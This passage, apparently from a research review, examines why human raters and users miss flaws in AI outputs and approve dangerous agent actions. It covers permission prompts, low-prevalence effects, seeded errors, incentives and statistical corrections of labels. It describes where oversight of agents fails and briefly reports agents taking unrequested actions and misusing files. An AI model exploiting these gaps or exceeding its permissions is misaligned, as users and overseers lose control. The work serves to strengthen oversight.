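Reading less can be sensible if people save their attention for risky requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. But most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so people may overestimate how well they spot risky requests.

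Permission prompts can make it difficult to tell safe actions from harmful ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine even though the file could contain any code. A person who reads every word of that prompt still can't tell a safe file from a harmful one, so the prompt limits their sensitivity however strict they are.

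Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including security flaws that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had given them too little information; a few reports involved both. Review therefore failed more often because users saw no prompt than because they misjudged one. But people rarely file a report when an approval goes well, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how risky either practice is.

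Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user's role contains a conflict, because the person who wants the task finished must also interrupt it to check for danger. They report no new experiment, but their argument fits the earlier flight simulation, in which people overlooked failures when they had other work to do.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Some proposed permission systems use past decisions to learn which requests to approve automatically. If a tired programmer clicks "approve" fifty times without reading, such a system could learn to grant the same permission from then on.

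## Tests of remedies for sequence effects

Most tests of remedies come from vision research, where people search images for letters, weapons or tumours. Planting extra targets has the best record there. It helps people find more of the rare real targets, but it often increases false alarms too. Researchers have tried only a few remedies on people who judge AI outputs, and some of those made no difference or backfired.

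### Randomized order

Companies commonly shuffle the items once per batch and show every rater the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each rater, so that the influence of the previous item mostly cancels out when the ratings are averaged. Separate orders also make it fairer to compare raters, because when all raters share an order and a bias, someone who resists the bias disagrees with the rest and may look unreliable.

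Sequence effects cancel out only when several raters judge each item. This remedy can't help at a permission prompt, where one person sees requests in the order they arise during the work.

Random order also doesn't help any rater catch more flaws, because when flaws are rare, shuffled outputs still contain long runs of correct ones. If 2% of outputs are flawed, about two thirds of the flawed ones will come after at least 20 correct outputs in a row.

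Randomizing the order of questions lets a company measure how much the order matters. If half the raters say whether a reply is harmful before they say whether it is rude, and the other half answer in the reverse order, the company can compare the two halves. But the average across all raters mixes two slightly different readings of "harmful", and the company still has to decide which one it wants.

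When raters compare two answers, the company should also randomize which answer appears on the left. Suppose a rater picks the left answer without reading in 10% of comparisons. A model whose answers are better half the time will win 55% of comparisons if it is always on the left, and 50% if the sides are random. Randomizing doesn't correct the careless choices, so a model whose answers are better 70% of the time will win only 68%, and the wrong labels will stay in the training data.

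### Seeded errors

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that many countries require, which projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. Research the paper cites found that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified. Some US airports also didn't report their data, and *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, charts the share that reported none in fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

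*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2007 laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 luggage scans, 2% of which contained a weapon. Among these scans, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 scans. Half the scans in the bursts contained a weapon, and people were told whether their answers were right. People then missed no more weapons in the scans where weapons were rare than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same.

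Bursts also work on professionals. In a later study of airport screeners, only the fourth of five sets of bags contained many weapons. The screeners detected weapons better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Sensitivity also improved, both in that study and in a study of people who screen cells for cervical cancer. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items, and the 2007 bursts added 40% to the work.

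Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In one experiment, 81 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. People found 74.4% of the real targets, compared with 68.7% when the researchers planted none, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

An eye-tracking experiment helps explain how people found more targets without more false alarms. They looked earlier at letters shaped like the target that the researchers planted most often, but didn't look at more letters before giving up. As a result, the share of target-containing displays in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Similarly, a rater who has just caught three planted date errors might check the dates first in the next answer.

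Planting one kind of error may not help raters find other kinds. When the planted targets were all Ts or all Os, people got no better at finding the other letter. In an older experiment, showing a water bottle in 44% of scans didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. If a company plants only wrong dates, its raters may still miss an invented court case.

For a rater who judges every output by the same threshold, signal detection theory gives the size of the trade. Take the rater with d' = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally, and who judges 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flawed. Adding 89 seeded errors lifts the error rate from 2% to 10%, and the rater's best threshold falls from 2.95 to 2.10:

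| | No seeds | 89 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to read | 1,000 | 1,089 |
| Real flaws caught, out of 20 | 3 | 9 |
| False alarms | 2 | 18 |

The seeds lead to about six more real catches and about 16 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm, before counting the extra reading. The company could in theory get the same result without seeds by convincing the rater that a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, but people adjust too little to such instructions, which is a reason to prefer seeds.

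*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether seeds, extra images that always contain a target, are a better use of time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on seeds, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In tests using fuzzy discs in place of tumours, the seeds increased both catches and false alarms, and people's ability to tell images with a target from those without stayed about the same. Only 14 people did the initial searching, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

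Those people knew that the researchers had added images with targets, so a company doesn't need to hide the fact that it uses seeds, but it does need to stop raters from recognising individual ones. If the rater in the example recognises all 89 seeds, they will score perfectly on them but still catch only 3 of the 20 real flaws. If they recognise half, they will catch about 7.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests two ways to make seeds. A company can alter a correct output, which is easy to do in bulk but may not produce a natural-looking mistake. Or it can reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected, if it has enough of them.

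Seeds can also damage trust. Raters who don't learn that an error was planted will blame the AI, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that people stayed wary long after a few confident wrong answers. A programmer who sees a planted command to delete files might stop using the agent altogether. Telling raters immediately that the error was planted avoids this, but also reveals that real errors are rarer than they seemed. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing anonymous results with the whole team. That could make seeds feel less like a trap, though the article reports no test of it. The company also has to remove every seed from the finished work.

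### Feedback on the right answer

Telling raters whether each verdict was right can make the effect of rarity worse. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed stronger evidence to report one, and this criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The rise was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every item than with none. Shifts tended to be bigger in smaller studies, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and the average is too high.

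The feedback does harm in this case because it is accurate. People learn from it how rare targets are, much as the students in the study by Jones and colleagues learned from feedback to rely on the AI.

Feedback on seeded errors doesn't have this drawback, because the seeds raise the error rate that the rater sees. Planted targets helped participants in Becker and colleagues' experiment even without feedback, but someone who overlooks a seed and isn't told can't learn from it. Participants who received feedback found 75.1% of targets, against 68.0% for those who didn't. Their lead was not significantly larger in the part of the experiment with planted targets, so they may have been better searchers regardless of feedback.

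An employer could instead give raters a summary at the end of a shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of such summaries on the criterion, but they had only six estimates, all from one publication. In an experiment they describe, summaries exaggerated how many tumours people had missed in mammograms, and people became too ready to report one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also supports false feedback as a remedy. An employer would find it hard to justify lying to raters about their work, and two raters who talked to each other might discover the lie.

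### Breaks, delays and second looks

A break may restore a tired rater's attention, but it won't make them forget that flaws are rare. It also has to come early, since people watching Mackworth's clock were already performing much worse in their second half-hour. In Anthropic's experiment, even a break that restored testers' early performance would have left them approving about five out of six dangerous commands.

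The previous score influenced workers in Mathur and colleagues' study most at the start of a session. If workers have to relearn the scale each time, scoring in many short sessions might produce more bias than scoring in one long session.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, and Coney suggests a weekly "AI skeptic" who looks for errors that others missed. The proposals are reasonable, but neither source reports testing them.

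Forcing people to search more thoroughly has a poor record. Becker and colleagues list several failures in image search, including a delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity. A compulsory five-second wait at a permission prompt might therefore help little, although a programmer who usually approves within a second has more room to improve than someone already searching an image.

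Studies disagree on whether a second searcher helps. In some, a person tended to miss the same targets as their partner. Dividing the targets between searchers may be better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for a different kind of target. A company could have one rater check the numbers in an AI-written report and another check the quotations.

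Another method changes the question. When researchers asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the effect of rarity disappeared. But people then have to pick an item in every display, including the many without a target. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned. The equivalent for an AI answer would be "Which claim is most likely to be wrong?" followed by "Is it wrong?" Raters would have to read the answer to name a claim, even if they then judged that claim too leniently.

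### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a remedy in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online participants and a simulated AI that gave nutrition advice. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong advice less often than when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away. People still followed some wrong advice, and they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

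People who answer before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, but they may still abandon their own. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students who abandoned correct answers had all answered alone first. A company could reduce this problem by recording both answers and sending disagreements to someone else, so that the original rater can't simply give in.

The method is practical only when judging independently takes little work. A rater can look up a company's emissions before seeing the AI's figure, which also prevents the rater from accepting that figure without checking it. Writing a 500-line program first to check the AI's version is impractical, since the AI was supposed to save that work.

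### Paying people to check

Bonuses for accuracy give raters less reason to check an AI's work as the AI improves. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a rater who accepts everything earns nearly the full bonus. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they conclude that a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged, or may skip human checks and accept occasional failures.

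Yin and colleagues prove a general version. In their model, a rater chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and more effort catches more of the AI's errors but costs the rater more. Suppose effort e catches a share e of the errors and costs e²/2 dollars per output. If the error rate is p and the company pays R dollars for each output that ends up correct, the rater's best effort is p × R. To get an effort of 0.5, the company must pay $25 per correct output when the error rate is 2%, and $250 when it is 0.2%. Even with more complicated bonuses, the amount needed grows without limit as errors become rarer, as long as pay depends only on whether finished outputs are correct.

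Seeded errors avoid this. If the company plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $10 for each one the rater corrects, the rater's best effort is 5% × $10, or 0.5 again. However rare real errors are, the bonuses then cost an average of $0.25 per output, not counting the cost of making the seeded errors.

The proof doesn't rule out a bounty for each real error that a rater catches. At an error rate of 2%, a $25 bounty would produce the same effort for the same $0.25 per output. But at 0.2% the bounty would have to be $250, and raters would see only one real error in 500 outputs. Many people would prefer smaller, steadier payments. Raters might also flag anything doubtful in the hope of a bounty. The model leaves out this problem because its raters never raise false alarms.

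All these results depend on the assumption that raters know the error rate and calculate their best response. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations with such raters. The evidence from real people is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect of rarity, but in the emissions experiment a bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. That bonus rewarded overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether paying raters for catching seeds would work.

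### Fewer requests

A company can ask people for approval less often instead of trying to make them more attentive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 commercial agent systems prompt users for approval while running, and noted that a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts. To reduce these prompts, users can write rules in advance, or an automated check can determine which actions need a person's approval.

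Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared approving every action with two other methods. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In another group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the rest to the participant.

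| | Approving every action | Automated check | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts for unrequested actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted.

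Selection could explain part of this, since people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive users to answer them. But selection can't explain much of the spending result, because 31 of 35 people chose "ask" there. Of those 31, 61% approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. Having written rules may have made people feel safer. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the reason, and some later recruits were all put in the rules group rather than assigned at random.

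The automated check is a better test of whether removing safe requests makes people stricter. It raised the share of prompts that were for unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, but people blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen actions may be too few for people to learn a new rate. An unrequested action also isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, 88% of the people who were asked to approve every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

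Signal detection theory predicts that the check's effect on the user depends on which requests it removes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the user is the rater with d' = 2. If the check approves 900 safe requests by itself, the user sees 100 requests, 20 of them harmful, and should catch about 12 instead of the 3 they would catch without the check. If the check instead blocks 18 harmful requests, the user sees the other 982, two of them harmful, and will almost certainly miss both. The second arrangement is still safer overall because the check has already stopped 18 harmful requests, but the company shouldn't count on the user as a backup.

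Narrower permissions could reduce requests without giving an agent too much freedom. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets a user allow, for example, searches within one folder instead of all future searches. It prompts the user again when the agent goes outside that folder. On recorded agent tasks, it automatically approved 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of actions that exceeded the permission. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the usual prompts. These results show that the software can detect when an agent exceeds its permission and that people like using it, but not that they choose good boundaries or read the remaining prompts more carefully.

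### The remedies compared

The table matches each remedy to the cause of missed flaws or biased scores that it should address.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Evidence | Tested on people judging AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each rater | Influence of the previous item on average scores; not misses | Strong in theory | The bias appeared in ratings of machine translations, but the remedy itself is untested there |
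| Seeded errors | Learned error rate; possibly attention | Good in image search, with more false alarms in several studies | Not as a remedy; Anthropic planted a command to measure misses |
| Feedback after every item | Mistaken beliefs about the error rate | Good evidence that it increases misses of rare targets | Yes; students accepted more AI errors after a good record |
| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue and lost attention | Mostly indirect | No direct test |
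| Forced delays | Hasty answers | Mostly negative in image search | Yes, as one of several designs that together reduced reliance on wrong advice |
| Judging first | Automation bias and accepting outputs unread | Moderate | Yes; it helped, but many people still gave up correct answers |
| Bonus for overall accuracy | Low effort | Weak, and weaker in theory as AI improves | Yes; no meaningful effect |
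| Bonus for catching seeded errors | Low effort | Theory and simulation only | No |
| Rules written by users | Too many requests | One experiment, with a negative result | Yes; people blocked fewer unrequested actions |
| Automated screening | Too many requests; can also replace human checks | Good at blocking dangerous commands, with no sign that people became stricter | Yes |

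## Measuring the bias and correcting the labels

The remedies described so far affect future ratings. But companies also hold large numbers of finished ratings, and have already trained models on many of them. If a company knows how often its raters approve flawed outputs, it can correct an overall approval rate with simple arithmetic. Working out which individual labels are wrong is much harder, especially when the same flaws fool every rater.

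### Miss rates by position in the session

To count misses, a company needs outputs that it knows are flawed. Experts can recheck a random sample of finished ratings, but if 2% of outputs are flawed, they will have to check about 5,000 to find 100 flaws. Planting known errors among the outputs costs less. Eckman and colleagues note that some labelling tasks include items with known labels to catch people who don't understand the task, so a company's old data may already contain some. If the records show when each rater saw these items, analysts can compare how often raters missed errors early and late in a session.

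The number of seeded errors a study needs depends on the size of the change it is meant to detect. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 105 seeded errors early and 105 late. If raters who normally miss 16% of flaws started missing 20.5%, as the drift in the tweet-labelling data would imply, a study would need about 1,150 at each position.

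These figures assume that each seeded error is shown to a different rater. A careless rater misses most of the errors they see, so five errors shown to one person provide less information than five shown to different people. If differences between raters account for a fifth of the variation, and each rater sees five errors at a single position, the 105 becomes about 190. Giving every rater both early and late errors avoids much of this loss. It also avoids comparing everyone at the start with only those who kept working to the end.

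In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw pairs of texts and picked the one that seemed human. They picked the text from the control group 45.87% of the time in the early third of their sessions, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the late third, so their choices didn't drift. But because they had to choose between two texts every time, they had no long run of approvals to get used to.

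A seeded error can also interrupt the run it is meant to measure. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The counts are small, but they suggest that errors seeded close together would partly measure the alertness caused by the previous one. Long, random gaps between seeded errors reduce this problem.

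Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend recording false alarms as well as misses. They calculate that if reviewers catch half the flaws and wrongly flag 5% of clean cases, a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases estimates d' with a standard error of about 0.25. If a company ran one such test early and another late, a fall in d' of less than about 0.7 could easily be chance. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. They also warn that seeded errors measure detection only of the kinds of error the company plants.

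Analysts can sometimes detect leniency without knowing which texts are flawed. *Averaging Bias* (2026) studies people who judge whether a text is faithful to its source. An AI judge scores each part of the text, and the researchers combine the scores using both a strict rule, which requires every part to be faithful, and a simple average. If people's verdicts match the average at least as closely as they match the strict rule, people are probably accepting texts with a few unfaithful parts. This test works only if the AI judge is accurate.

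Mitchell and colleagues mention a simpler measure, which is whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. It doesn't require outputs with known flaws, but disagreement would also fall if the agent improved.

### Correcting an approval rate

Raters approve most correct outputs and some flawed ones, and the overall approval rate is a mixture of the two:

observed approval = (share correct × approval of correct outputs) + (share flawed × approval of flawed outputs)

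Since the two shares add up to 1, we can solve for the share that is correct:

true share correct = (observed approval − approval of flawed outputs) / (approval of correct outputs − approval of flawed outputs)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that judge other models' outputs, and the same arithmetic works for human raters. Suppose raters approve 98% of correct outputs, 40% of flawed ones and 92.2% of all outputs. The true share of correct outputs is then (92.2 − 40)/(98 − 40), or 90%. Among 1,000 outputs, about 40 of the 922 approved ones are therefore flawed, but the correction can't identify which ones.

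When flaws are rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If only 2% of outputs were flawed, the same raters would approve 96.84% overall. If a company thought the raters approved 97% of correct outputs, instead of 98%, it would estimate that 0.3% were flawed. Testing the raters on 200 correct outputs isn't enough to reliably distinguish 97% from 98%. The correction can also produce impossible figures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three known examples of titles that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

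*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when raters approve flawed outputs nearly as often as correct ones, because the denominator is close to zero. If raters approve everything, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker reported no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them.

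Even with large samples, the company has to assume that its raters' error rates stay the same, but a run of correct outputs may change them. Suppose that raters approved 40% of flawed outputs in the test but 60% during a long shift. An overall approval rate of 92.2% would then mean that 15% of outputs were flawed, not 10%.

Seeding errors can change how often raters make mistakes. The earlier rater with d' = 2 misses 83% of flaws when 2% of outputs are flawed, but only 54% when seeded errors raise the share to 10%. If a company used error rates from the seeded batch to correct ratings of an ordinary batch, it would estimate that 103% of the ordinary outputs were correct. It should apply the correction only to ratings made under the same conditions as the test.

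*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate a margin of error for the corrected figure. The researchers resampled both their data and their estimates of the classifier's error rates 10,000 times and looked at how much the result varied. They had to assume the error rates held for a kind of comparison they hadn't tested. A company that reuses last year's error rates for a new chatbot makes a similar assumption, which is risky if flaws have become rarer.

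### When the majority misses more

Majority voting helps only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong about the output. If three independent raters each miss 16% of flaws, the majority misses 7%. If each misses 83%, the majority misses 92%, and a majority of five such raters misses 96%.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this limit in its experiments. Pooling more judgments reduced misses in every condition except one, where only 10% of items were targets and individual raters missed more than half of them.

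A company can send an output for a second check if even one rater flags it. With three raters who each miss 83% of flaws, this rule reduces misses to 57%. It raises false alarms only to about 0.5% of correct outputs, because raters this reluctant to flag anything seldom flag a correct output. But these figures assume that the raters miss different flaws. If all three miss the same ones, extra raters add nothing under either rule.

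### Models of individual raters

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used this method to label videos, describes the procedure. A program guesses the correct label for each item from the raters' votes, then uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It guesses the labels again, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

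The method can correct a majority that is too reluctant to flag flaws. Suppose three of the raters who miss 83% of flaws judge an output, and one flags it while two accept it. If 2% of outputs are flawed, this one has about a 60% chance of being flawed, because these raters often accept flawed outputs but rarely flag sound ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three raters per item whose errors depended on the true category. The Dawid–Skene method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

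The method fails when raters make the same errors. If every rater approves an invented court case because it looks plausible, the model counts their agreement as evidence that the case is real and raises its estimate of how reliable they are. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists versions of the model that allow for groups of similar raters or for correlated behaviour. These can help when some raters resist the bias, but they cannot distinguish a mistake shared by every rater from a correct judgment without outside information.

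Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A shared bias, if present, raises the second figure to 80%. An analyst is initially 70% confident that a label is correct and 40% confident that the bias is present. In fact, the label is wrong and the bias is present. If the analyst ignores the bias and treats the reviews as independent, each new review will on average increase their confidence, until they are practically certain that the wrong label is correct. If they allow for the bias, their confidence will settle at about 78%, however many more reviews they collect.

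Yang and colleagues prove that another kind of check can break this deadlock if the bias affects it differently. For example, a company could ask someone for a new label instead of asking whether the existing one is right. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, their method reduced expected losses by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the simulations gave the method the exact strength of the bias, which a real company would have to estimate.

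Another approach gives each rater an adjustable constant, called a random intercept, that represents a leaning towards certain answers. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, added these constants to a language model that predicted whether people would say that one sentence follows from another. The constants imply considerable response sets. If nothing in the sentences favoured any answer, a quarter of raters would choose "neutral" less than 23% of the time and another quarter would choose it more than 42% of the time. The constants improved predictions for raters whose earlier answers the model had been trained on, but gave no reliable advantage for new raters.

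Random intercepts measure how far each rater departs from the average, and these departures are assumed to average zero. If every rater is equally prone to saying yes, the departures are all zero, and the shared bias remains in the estimates of the correct labels.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use similar statistics to separate four sources of disagreement: difficult items, the rater's stable habits, changes from one occasion to another, and different interpretations of the task. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices, then judged everyone's labels and explanations two months later. A typical judge accepted about 90% of them. Under the model, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept an estimated 76%, and one a standard deviation more lenient than average would accept 97%. These estimates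 are rough because there were only four judges.

Chew and colleagues found signs that certain pairs of people consistently understood each other's labels better than other pairs did. They caution that these pairs may share a mental shortcut rather than a considered interpretation. The study did not model fatigue or learning, so it can't show whether the judges became more lenient as they worked.

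### What a trained model learns

When raters choose between two answers, a general readiness to approve has no effect. Developers usually train reward models on these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an answer wins depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. If a rater would give both answers an extra point, the difference stays the same. A preference for one side of the screen does have an effect, and enters as a constant, b:

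chance that the left answer wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(left score − right score + b)))

If b is 0.4, the left answer wins about 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. Random placement cancels most of this advantage. Developers can also estimate b from old data and remove the bias, if placement varied and was recorded.

A bias that depends on the answers themselves doesn't cancel out. If raters are more willing to accept long or confident answers, they will choose those answers too often wherever they appear.

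With approve/reject ratings, the yes-tendency stays in the data. If raters approve 98% of correct answers and 40% of flawed ones, a model that predicts approval perfectly will give a certainly flawed answer a score of 40%. A filter that passes anything scoring above 50% will let through an answer with only a 20% chance of being correct, because that answer scores 52%. The company can remove this distortion by applying the rate correction to the model's scores.

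The scores still rank answers in the right order as long as raters miss all kinds of flaw equally often, but the ranking can go wrong when some flaws are harder to spot. Suppose raters approve 90% of answers with invented court cases but only 20% of answers with wrong dates. An answer that certainly contains an invented case will have a predicted approval of 90%, while an otherwise correct answer with a 15% chance of a wrong date will get about 86%. Training a chatbot to raise this score would favor the answer with the invented case. The same could happen with paired comparisons, since raters who don't notice that a case is invented may choose the answer that cites it.

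The order of the outputs also matters. If one chatbot's answers always come late in the session, when raters have grown less careful, the reward model may learn to favour that chatbot's style.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Developers can also discard ratings from people who seem unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used to train chatbots don't express stable opinions. For example, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

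The researchers tested the effects of filtering out inconsistent raters on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They measured each person's consistency by how much less their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, than across random groups of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the paper reports that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

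Filtering may have a smaller effect than the published figure suggests. In simulations that drew five raters for each prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when only consistent raters took part, and 11 flipped when only inconsistent raters did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which suggests that the published figure combines both comparisons.

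It is also unclear whether the filter removes bias or people with a different view. Careless answers could explain the 13-point gap if most of the prompts deserve high ratings, since random answers average about 50. In that case, filtering would improve the labels. But the prompts within a theme differ, so a careful rater who considers most questions about self-harm innocent and a few dangerous will give widely varying ratings and may count as inconsistent. Filtering would then remove permissive raters and make the labels stricter.

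Age, sex, ethnicity and politics explained little of the inconsistency among the 97 people in that analysis, so the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group in particular. It could still remove one side of a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

Repeating identical items would be a fairer test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But they acknowledge that consistent answers aren't necessarily valid. A rater who approves everything without reading it will pass this test, and only a reversed question or a deliberately planted error would expose that habit.

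They also don't show whether filtering improves reward models. A developer could test this by training one reward model on all the ratings and another on only those left after filtering, then comparing both on outputs that experts have checked. Judging the models by the majority verdict of the remaining raters would favour the second model, because it was trained on those raters' judgements.
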